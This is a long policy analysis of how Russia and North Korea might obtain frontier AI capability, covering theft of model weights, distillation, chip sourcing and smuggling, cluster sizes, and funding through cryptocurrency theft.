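RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

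The size of the file helps the defenders. If a thief can move data out at one megabyte a second without attracting attention, a terabyte takes nearly 12 days. At a tenth of that speed it takes almost four months, and the developer may have released a better model by then. Some of RAND's experts thought that limiting the flow of data was extremely useful, while others thought it was ineffective and a burden on legitimate work.

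Know-how has no such protection. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought an overheard phone call could give away an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The laboratories started from a low level of security. In the undated essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blamed incentives. A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model, and if it alone spends heavily on security, its competitors move ahead.

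Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did so as a precaution, before it was sure the model required them. Its policy at the time listed criminals, terrorists and corporate spies among the attackers that these measures should resist. It included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods, so a Russian operation aimed specifically at Anthropic would have fallen outside the standard.

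Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps these protections and extends them to insider threats. It also includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic doubts that it can reach the higher levels alone and cites RAND's conclusion about state attackers, according to an unofficial summary of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

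When OpenAI saw signs that its Astra model might cross its Critical threshold for hacking ability, it required isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights for work on the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, found that hacking ability was the main reason for the report's changes, including those on weight security. A model that is good at breaking into computers is worth more to a thief and may also help a thief get in.

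Outsiders cannot easily tell how far these measures have gone. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some model weights were still stored on researchers' own laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the highest security level, appeared only in 2026. Even before the recent tightening, a criminal gang would probably have found it hard to steal a flagship model. But Wildeford and Delaney thought, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that China very likely could steal one if it wanted to, and the laboratories have published nothing since then that rules this out.

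### What thieves are known to have taken

The weights of frontier models have leaked before, but no state is known to have been responsible. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's Llama spread online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Both companies soon published comparable models themselves, so the leaks did them little harm.

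In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, while still employed at Google he copied thousands of pages on the chips and software of its AI supercomputers and was planning his own company in China. The stolen documents covered know-how and did not include a trained model.

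The largest public accusation concerns distillation. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that distills models can therefore stay close to the frontier as long as it has access.

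Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, from internet addresses, account data and in some cases confirmation from other firms. Its claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is less well supported. Anthropic favours strict export controls on chips and used the accusation to argue for them. The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to tell how much better the resulting models became.

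The companies accused of paying resellers for millions of Claude's answers probably did not have Claude's weights in early 2026, because a company with its own copy would have little reason to buy the answers. An intelligence agency might still have stolen a copy and not shared it.

None of these cases involves Russia or North Korea, and there is no public evidence that either has stolen a frontier model's weights or run a distillation campaign of this kind. This lack of evidence only weakly suggests that they haven't. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the top operations they know of never become public.

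Russia and North Korea both have hackers who could try to steal models. Microsoft disclosed in early 2024 that Russia's foreign intelligence service had read its senior managers' email and accessed some of its source code. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, but this is little more than a guess based on a defector's claim. NK Insider's *North Korea's new cybercriminals* summarises the US intelligence assessment of March 2026, which describes North Korean hackers evading sanctions, stealing money and spying to fill gaps in weapons technology. AI know-how would be a natural next target, since North Korea places many IT workers in foreign companies under false names.

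Russia and North Korea also benefit from distillation by others. If Moonshot trained its models to code on Claude's outputs, anyone who downloads those models gets some of Claude's coding ability without the risk of distilling it themselves.

### What a terabyte is worth

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. To run the model at a useful speed, the chips have to hold the weights in their own memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 8 × 288 = 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and more than a terabyte of working space. The model's size is realistic, since the open model Kimi K3 is about one and a half times as large.

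A single server can answer many users at once because it processes their requests together. That may be enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. But a state that wanted 20,000 copies working around the clock as programmers, analysts and researchers, each on its own eight-chip server, would need 160,000 chips. At about 14 kilowatts per server, it would also need about 280 megawatts of electricity before cooling. The 300 servers that a Kazakh bank has been ordering would run about 300 copies, if each has eight chips. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each additional running copy needs its own server. The state's supply of chips therefore determines how much a stolen model can do for it.

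Theft adds little for a state that only wants AI good enough for its army and ministries, because models it can download already do most of these jobs. Hacking is the exception, since developers withhold the models that are best at it or weaken their hacking abilities before release. Russian hackers could run a stolen model of Mythos Preview's class on a single server and search for software vulnerabilities without being monitored. This is the strongest reason for Russia or North Korea to attempt a theft, though North Korea would also need better hardware than the old graphics cards it reportedly uses.

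A thief would still have too few chips to match the leader. The leader can assign thousands of copies of its model to designing the next one, while a thief with a few dozen servers must choose between research and everything else. A single theft helps less as AI does more of the work of developing AI, because the number of running copies then matters more.

Stolen weights would not protect a nervous state's missile silos from a leader that had pulled far ahead, but they could help in smaller ways. The state could test its command networks with the tool an attacker would use, and it would learn what the leader's models can do. Wildeford and Delaney think that theft might keep China competitive even if its own AI industry couldn't keep up, which could spare it from having to threaten anyone. China could make much better use of stolen weights than Russia could, because it has far more chips.

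The leader would naturally respond to theft by tightening security, which could also make a state that is behind more nervous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world in which states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. In that world, security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. A laboratory that reached SL5 would keep Russian spies away from its weights, but it would also prevent them from finding out if the leader was less far ahead than Moscow feared.

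### What espionage achieved before

Stealing the design of the American atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that spying had brought the Soviet programme forward by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that it saved one to two years. Soviet physicists could check the stolen information and would have built a bomb without it. Holloway thinks the pace of the programme depended more on the supply of uranium than on knowledge. A state with stolen algorithms and too few chips would likewise be held back by its supply of chips.

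Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the effect of industrial spying across East Germany's economy. They used the records of its foreign intelligence service, which cover everything its informants sent home from 1970 to 1989, and compared the flow of reports relevant to each industry with the later change in that industry's productivity gap with West Germany. Industries that received more information caught up more. They estimate that without the spying, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

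That is a substantial return on stolen documents, but East Germany was still far behind West Germany in 1989. A few high-quality reports accounted for most of the gain, which was largest in industries already close to the West German frontier. If the same holds for AI, Russia, which has its own model builders, would gain more from stolen know-how than North Korea. The study covers industries such as machinery and chemicals, so the figure itself can't be applied to AI.

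Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are more pessimistic about copying. They argue that weapons have become so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build them now lies in the experience of large organisations, which spies cannot copy. Before the First World War, Germany soon built battleships to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*. China had much more trouble imitating the American F-22 fighter, despite years of hacking and the chance to study foreign aircraft. It struggled especially with jet engines, where small differences in materials and manufacturing decide whether an engine works. China's engines have since improved a great deal, so the argument explains why copying takes time better than it shows that copying fails.

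### Why weights are not blueprints

A thief who steals a drawing of a jet engine still needs the alloys, machine tools and experienced workers to build it, but a stolen model is a finished product. Its developer has already turned tacit knowledge, failed experiments and months of computing into the model's weights, and a copy of them is as good as the original. The obstacle that Gilli and Gilli describe therefore hardly applies to using stolen weights. It does apply to building the next model, because training frontier models relies on the kind of shared experience they have in mind. For example, an engineer who has learned how to keep a training run on tens of thousands of chips from failing can't write all of that down.

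Stolen weights would also lose their value faster than the bomb plans Fuchs passed on. The Soviet Union needed only a few bombs to change what the United States could risk, and a bomb built to the 1945 design could still have destroyed a city twenty years later. The value of a stolen model depends on how good other people's models are. A model that finds vulnerabilities nobody else can find is a serious weapon, but it finds far fewer once defenders have used an equally good model to repair the same software. Anthropic has been giving organisations access to Mythos Preview for this defensive work, so a thief who took a year to get the model would find some of its best targets already repaired.

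A model also depends on software that connects it to other programs, checks its work and lets it carry out long tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class such software as know-how, because it can make a model much more capable without changing the weights. A thief who took only the weights would have to build or copy this software. Russian programmers could probably do so, since they already adapt Qwen and DeepSeek for the armed forces.

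## Getting chips: Chinese supply, foreign data centres and smuggling

A state that steals a model can use it only as much as its chips allow, and chips are harder to get than the model. A factory has to make each chip, and somebody has to sell it, ship it and take it through customs. Chips can also be counted, which gives governments something to control.

The chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. In its 2024 paper on the models, Meta attributed more than half of them to the processors and their memory. Meta can ask its suppliers for replacements, but a buyer under sanctions has to smuggle in spare parts or strip some servers to repair others. Chips that keep working still lose value as faster ones appear.

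The United States has restricted semiconductor exports to Russia since February 2022, and the rules also reach many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia stopped selling in Russia that year. North Korea faces an older and broader ban. According to Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026), UN Security Council resolutions, including 2397, forbid sending it electronic products and parts. To get modern chips, either country needs a supplier outside American control, a data centre abroad, or a smuggler.

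### Chips from China

In May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian state television that Sberbank hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but he didn't say which ones. Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese chip at the time, still trailed Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024 (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the Ascend 950.

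Six months later there was still no announced deal. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that Gref had gone to China to discuss access to its most advanced chips, but that a person with knowledge of the talks called them inconclusive. It is unclear from this one anonymous source whether China refused, asked too high a price or had no chips to spare.

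Scarcity probably explains much of this. Huawei sells to the Chinese companies whose models Beijing wants to be the best in the world, and Sberbank would be a small customer beside them. The American rule of 19 November on foreign data centres will presumably make those companies want even more Chinese chips. Fear of American punishment matters less for Huawei, because the United States has heavily restricted it for years.

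A deal would also help Russia less than the same number of Nvidia chips. The Ascend 950 on sale in May was the inference version, which is better at running GigaChat than at training its successor. Sberbank's engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia hardware. Still, buying Chinese chips is the only way Russia could openly get large numbers of chips for years, along with engineers and spare parts. Beijing would then have leverage that it lacks when Russia downloads models, because it could stop supplying the spare parts.

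### Data centres in other countries

A state can also use chips in foreign data centres remotely. A new Russian decree allows companies to do this if the security services give permission. Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones hit data centres in Russia. The decree is in tension with the March draft law on keeping AI development inside the country. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said publicly whether it will move anything abroad.

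Kazakhstan is the obvious place to go. It has good relations with both Moscow and the West, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in November 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in its market. He also called Yandex the biggest employer in Kazakhstan. The Russian daily Kommersant reported that Gref often visits the Kazakh capital and regularly discusses AI with Tokayev, according to AsiaOne. Sberbank did not comment.

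The chips are part of an order for up to 300 servers that the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding announced in October, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The servers use B300 chips, a newer generation than the H200, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They would be the first part of a planned $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub".

No public evidence shows that a Russian company has used these servers or arranged to. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but renounced his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. His company is listed on Nasdaq in New York, so American sanctions would hurt it badly. The hub would also need more Nvidia chips as it grew, and the United States could block them.

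However, renting would be hard for outsiders to detect. Shipping a server across a border creates customs records, but if a Russian subsidiary rented computing time in Astana, the only record would be its account with the data centre's operator. Washington would have to rely on the operator to check who its customers were and what they were doing.

North Korea could also rent cloud capacity under a false name. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* summarises a 2024 study in which Hyuk Kim warned that the country could get around sanctions this way and urged cloud companies to vet their customers more strictly. North Korean IT workers already pass identity checks to get foreign jobs, so they should be able to open a cloud account. But renting a cluster large enough to train a serious model costs millions of dollars a month, and a new customer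 spending that much attracts attention.

As with hosted models, the operator of rented chips can close the account overnight. Russia's security services would also have to trust a foreign data centre with any data they processed there. Renting therefore suits commercial work, such as training the next GigaChat, better than weapons design.

### Smuggled servers

Most smuggled AI chips go to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, but even 10,000 chips would make a cluster far larger than any known in Russia.

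The main American prosecutions also concern China:

- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Officials stopped later shipments of newer chips.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, mainly to China. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.
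- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China. They alleged that a buyer in Southeast Asia had ordered about $2.5 billion worth and had used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

These cases show that smugglers can move whole server racks for enough money. They are weak evidence that Russia and North Korea could get racks the same way, because both would need to outbid Chinese customers. Chinese customers are also easier to supply, since they can repair the machines and the racks don't have to cross a second border.

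Russia's best documented supply of chips came through India. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies had become the largest suppliers of restricted technology to Russia after China, and had shipped advanced servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components. The exporters, some of them pharmaceutical companies, were not smuggling under Indian law, because India has not joined the Western sanctions. The United States has since sanctioned some Indian firms over such trade.

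Bloomberg's original reporting traced 1,111 Dell servers. If each held the usual eight processors, the shipments contained nearly 9,000. That would be a large addition for a country whose companies reportedly train on pre-2022 chips, so the halt in imports that Reuters describes was evidently incomplete. It is unclear who ended up with the servers. If Sberbank had received most of them, Gref would have had less reason to seek chips in China.

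### Why drones are easier to equip

Western chips still reach Russian weapons in large numbers. Ukrainian military intelligence's database of foreign components from captured and downed Russian weapons had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. CSIS identified the 705 drone parts in it that could support onboard AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

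The percentages are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters, so an American chip that a Russian trader bought in Shenzhen counts as American. China is the main channel through which such parts reach Russia, often by way of other countries, so the 9% figure greatly understates its importance to Russia's supply. The database covers only what Ukraine has recovered, and CSIS cautions that finding a capable processor in a drone doesn't prove that the drone flew itself.

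The most telling parts are Nvidia Jetsons, small computers for robots and cameras. Ukrainians found them in a Shahed-136, the V2U and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. In August 2026 Ukraine said it had also found one in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71 "Monochrome". This may mean that the missile uses AI, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

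As Shilov notes, the controls on AI accelerators don't cover hardware that only runs models locally. Sanctions forbid sending much of this hardware to Russia, but a shop in almost any other country can sell a Jetson board to anyone, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars. Each board can guide a drone on its own, so if customs officers seize half a shipment, the rest is still useful.

A training cluster gives a smuggler none of these advantages. It needs thousands of matching chips in heavy servers, with fast networking between them, and few companies make either. The buyer also needs a building with enough power and cooling. Half a cluster can still train a model, but it takes about twice as long, and the model may be out of date when it is finished.

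Russia seems to have chosen its priorities accordingly. *"Sovereign" Means Military*, from the independent Russian science outlet T-invariant, argues that the country favours military uses of AI for which enormous computing power matters less. The chip controls have so far inconvenienced a state that wants AI good enough for its army more than they have blocked it.

### North Korea's graphics cards

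Most of what outsiders know about North Korea's hardware comes from its scientists' papers. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state think tank, studied AI papers that North Korean researchers published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The Taiwanese article *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) reports that the papers mention two Nvidia graphics cards, the Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. The Snapdragon is a phone processor, and the institute takes its use as a sign that North Korea has begun testing AI on small devices.

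Some accounts of an earlier INSS report, from November 2025, name a different card. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* calls it the "RTX 2700", a card Nvidia has never sold. Somebody has probably swapped two digits of the RTX 2070, the card named in the later report, which Nvidia launched in 2018 for gaming. A reader could easily take the "2700" for something more powerful.

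The institute concluded that North Korea has servers of the size a research institute would use, but found no proof of anything larger. It thinks the parts may have come through the second-hand market or third countries. Its earlier report described a supply network centred on China, with help from traders and financial channels in Southeast Asia.

North Korean researchers have used this equipment to work on face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking moving objects in video. They have long specialised in methods that need little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). In 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026), Choi Hyun-kyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information calls the country a "resource-constrained fast follower", which imports open models and shrinks them.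 Choi thinks its researchers understand the mathematics well, but says the country's performance claims need checking.

Hardware of this kind is more useful for weapons than for chatbots. Kim reports in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that in October 2026 North Korea showed drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles that it said used small AI models. Some military tasks take little computing. Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, used just 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that spots military targets, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*. The company later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases.

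North Korea may also have better chips than its papers show. Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources in and around North Korea, reported in January 2026 that state agencies were ordering top-of-the-line graphics processors despite prices of tens of thousands of dollars each. It said the buyers were mostly agencies that run hacking teams or military research, and that smugglers brought the processors in from the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Jilin. The report rests on one source in China and gives no models or quantities. But it is plausible, and a military laboratory would leave its best equipment out of a paper in a foreign journal.

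### Cluster sizes within reach

The comparison below uses 200,000 chips of the B300's class as a cautious figure for a frontier cluster. It shows how long each cluster would take to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is the figure for the largest released Chinese model and about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a B300 at 2.5 times that. The training times assume that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed and that nothing breaks.

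| Cluster | Chips | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Chang Guang's, for spotting military targets | 16 (A800) | about 300 years |
| A guess at what North Korea could smuggle | 200 (H100) | about 8 years |
| Freedom Holding's order in Kazakhstan | 2,400 (B300) | about 3 months |
| The servers that India shipped to Russia, all in one place | 8,900 (H100) | about 2 months |
| A frontier cluster | 200,000 (B300 class) | about 1 day |

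The North Korean figure is the least certain. Two hundred chips at $30,000 each would cost $6 million and fit in 25 servers, few enough for smugglers to carry over a river border in small batches. They would draw about 350 kilowatts, so the electricity shortage that Kim mentions would prevent a frontier cluster but not one this small. At the same rate, 200,000 chips would need 350 megawatts before cooling, about an eighth of all the power North Korea produces, if South Korean estimates of around 25 terawatt-hours a year are right. A building with that much equipment would also be visible in satellite images, and 38 North has seen no such building.

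North Korea could plausibly assemble dozens to a few hundred modern chips. That is enough to run a large open or stolen model, adapt it for hacking and train small models for weapons, but not enough to train a comparable large model of its own.

Russia could realistically have a cluster of a few thousand modern chips, and possibly one of around 10,000 if the Indian shipments went to a single owner or China relents. The government wants more, and its AI strategy would raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a thousand petaflops) by 2030, CSIS reports. The strategy appears to use the same measure as the TOP500 ranking. If so, one exaflop is about three of Nebius's 338-petaflop machines, or at least 30,000 H100s. Even then, the whole country would have only about a seventeenth of the computing power of one frontier cluster today.

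With the Kazakh servers, or the Indian ones, Russia could in principle repeat the main training run of a large Chinese model in the two or three months shown in the table. But it would also need chips for the experiments that come before the main run, which the table leaves out. In the three months that 2,400 chips would need for one attempt, a laboratory with 200,000 could make more than eighty of the same size, which is the disadvantage Gref complained about. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a cluster 83 times smaller than the leader's is also roughly two years and nine months behind, and it falls further behind each year unless its owner keeps buying chips.

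## Paying for AI with stolen money

A state that smuggles or rents chips has to pay for them. Russia can use its export earnings and its banks, but North Korea's economy produced only about $29 billion in 2025. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a theft the FBI blames on North Korea. That equals 22% of North Korea's annual output, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026).

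### How the money comes in

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin exists as entries in a public ledger called a blockchain. Anyone with the secret key to an account can move its contents, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Exchanges keep the keys for millions of customers, so a thief who gets into the system that approves transfers can empty an exchange quickly.

North Korean hackers usually begin by deceiving an employee. The group behind the largest thefts, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor, may have only about a dozen members, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. In February 2025 it stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after compromising the laptop of a developer at another company that Bybit relied on. At Binance it deceived an engineer with a fake job interview, then spent months moving through colleagues' computers.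 Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

North Korean IT workers bring in smaller sums more steadily. Thousands of North Korean software developers live in China, Russia and elsewhere and take remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or rented identities (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). An accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptop at home so that the worker appears to be there. The workers often do the job they were hired for, and they send most of their pay to the regime. In one case, 64 American companies paid $943,069 in salaries, or about $15,000 each, so the scheme needs many jobs to be worthwhile. The UN estimates that it brings in $250 million to $600 million a year. Some workers also pass information to the hackers, which can lead to a large theft.

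### The amounts

North Korea's hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51% more than the year before, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). That was about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

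The total for 2026 is much higher, mostly because of a single night's theft from Binance. TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $7.4 billion by 30 October, or 85% of the value of all such thefts worldwide. Without Binance, the total would be about $1 billion for the ten months. At the end of June, the total was $643 million, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*, a Thai report of TRM's figures.

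US intelligence agencies estimated in March 2026 that North Korea makes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, NK Insider reports. The US Treasury counted at least $2.8 billion in stolen cryptocurrency from January 2024 to September 2025, or $1.6 billion a year. Two billion dollars is therefore a reasonable, slightly high estimate for a year without a record theft. The amounts are fairly reliable because anyone can see the transfers on the blockchain. Attributing the thefts to North Korea takes more judgement, and the country denies responsibility.

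### Turning it into cash

Stolen cryptocurrency is hard to spend. Some of it is in stablecoins, tokens that the issuing company keeps worth a dollar and can freeze. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, froze about $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, so the thieves have been swapping other coins for it and then mixing their bitcoins with other people's to hide where the money came from.

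Three weeks after the theft, the analysis company Elliptic thought the thieves had cashed out very little. About $2.35 billion remained in wallets it could link to them, according to The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026). Waiting can lose the thieves money, since the 18,720 bitcoins taken directly from Binance were worth $1.48 billion at the time of the theft but about $1.2 billion at the price on 20 November.

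Elliptic expects the thieves to sell through private brokers and Chinese money-laundering networks. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), so the remaining $2.35 billion would add about 15% to their 2025 volume. They could probably launder it over time, for a fee that isn't publicly known.

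### Missiles are documented, AI is inferred

Several governments and the United Nations have provided evidence that North Korea's stolen money pays for weapons. US intelligence agencies think it does, and the US Justice Department says the country's IT work and thefts fund weapons "and other priorities". UN experts said in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Adam Farrar, a former White House official now at Bloomberg Economics, told The Straits Times that there now seems to be enough money for conventional forces too, including naval vessels and drone technology. According to 38 North, the IT workers' earnings can also pay for ports and other infrastructure.

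None of these sources traces stolen money to the purchase of an AI chip, but it is reasonable to infer that North Korea spends some of it on AI. The hacking agencies that bring in the money also use AI, and Daily NK's source in China said that such agencies were among the buyers of expensive graphics processors. Also, if stolen bitcoin pays for missile parts, the state can spend some of its other income on computers, and nobody could follow that on a blockchain.

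North Korea appears to have earned more from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine than from hacking. The Korea Times cites an estimate that it has earned $22 billion from the war since 2022, while TRM estimates that it has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017. Russia may have paid partly in oil, food or weapons, which North Korea can't use to buy chips.

### What two billion dollars buys

Freedom Holding's order in Kazakhstan covers up to 300 current eight-chip AI servers for hundreds of millions of dollars, so $700,000 per server, including networking, is a fair guess. If North Korea could spend a full $2 billion at that price, it would get about 2,860 servers with a total of about 23,000 chips. That is nearly ten times the Kazakh order and about a ninth of a frontier cluster of 200,000 chips.

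The four biggest American spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, together planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Two billion dollars is about 0.3% of that, or one day's spending, and the $7.4 billion of 2026 would cover less than four days.

North Korea can't spend all the stolen money on AI. The next table uses three guesses: launderers' fees, later seizures and falling prices take 30% of what the thieves keep; other spending, such as missiles, warships and imports, takes 85% of the rest; and smugglers charge twice the normal price.

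| | A $2 billion year | 2026, to 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $2 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Left after the Binance freeze | $2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Left after laundering, seizures and price falls | $1.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Left for AI | $210 million | $490 million |
| Smuggled servers it would buy | 150 | 350 |

How many servers the regime could pay for depends mostly on how much it wants AI. If Kim Jong Un spent half of the money laundered in an ordinary year on AI, he could pay for 500 servers.

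A budget of $210 million is more than enough for AI that is good enough for North Korea's army and hackers. The 200 or so older chips that the country might smuggle would cost about $6 million, and 150 new servers could run about 150 copies of a trillion-parameter model. But the budget is far too small to match the leader, since the four American companies spend that much in two and a half hours.

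Servers would also do little to protect the regime from an American first strike. The same money would probably protect it better if spent on mobile missile launchers, because it is harder to find and destroy them all when there are more of them. The documented spending on missiles makes sense for a state that cares most about its safety.

### What money cannot do alone

A buyer gets as many chips as it can afford or as many as sellers will deliver, whichever is fewer. If smugglers can get only 200 chips across the Chinese border in a year, a buyer with $6 million and a buyer with $2 billion both get 200 chips. Stolen money helps only while the budget is the smaller limit, and North Korea is probably limited by supply instead.

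North Korea's hardware fits this explanation. By Chainalysis's count, the country had stolen a total of $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, yet its scientists' papers still mention a gaming card from 2018. But the papers may leave out better machines, and the regime may have preferred to spend the money on missiles. Sberbank is a cleaner test because it is rich and doesn't need to launder its money, and it has still announced no deal for Chinese chips.

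If North Korea offered smugglers double the price, some of the servers now going to Chinese buyers might go to Pyongyang instead. A higher price would therefore buy more than 200 chips, but it would also draw in more middlemen, any of whom could reveal the smuggling.

Bribing insiders may be a better use of the money. A $10 million bribe is 0.5% of the takings in a year when North Korean hackers steal $2 billion, and an employee with access to a frontier model's weights could be worth far more than that to a hacking unit. Money might also persuade people whom the hackers could not trick. But a stolen model would still be of limited use to the regime if it lacked chips.

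The reply is strongest for rented computing. Assuming a price of $5 an hour for each chip, $210 million would rent about 4,800 chips of the B300's class for a year, four times as many as the same money would buy from smugglers. Those chips could repeat the main training run of the largest released Chinese model in about seven weeks. North Korea could afford this even in an ordinary year. It would still need a cloud company to accept a customer with a false identity and a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars, and to keep serving that customer until the run was finished. A hacking unit that only wanted to run a downloaded model would need a much smaller account, which would be easier to hide and take almost none of the budget.

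In each case, the stolen money supports another option, whether smuggling chips, stealing weights or borrowing computing. It makes that option more likely to work but buys no AI on its own. Its value therefore depends on rules that others set and enforce. If cloud companies checked their customers strictly and China policed its border, North Korea could steal twice as much money and have no more AI than before.

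### AI as a tool for theft

AI may help North Korea steal more money, which could then pay for more AI. The best evidence is of hackers using AI to deceive people. The security company CrowdStrike found hackers using it to create fake people and video-conference settings for sham job interviews, Gerut reports. In a separate operation, which has stolen more than $400 million in 18 months, hackers invite a victim's contacts to fake video meetings and play recorded footage of someone they know. They have now added deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, according to Mint. CrowdStrike also identified 45 operations by North Korean IT workers in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, although it may just have become better at spotting them.

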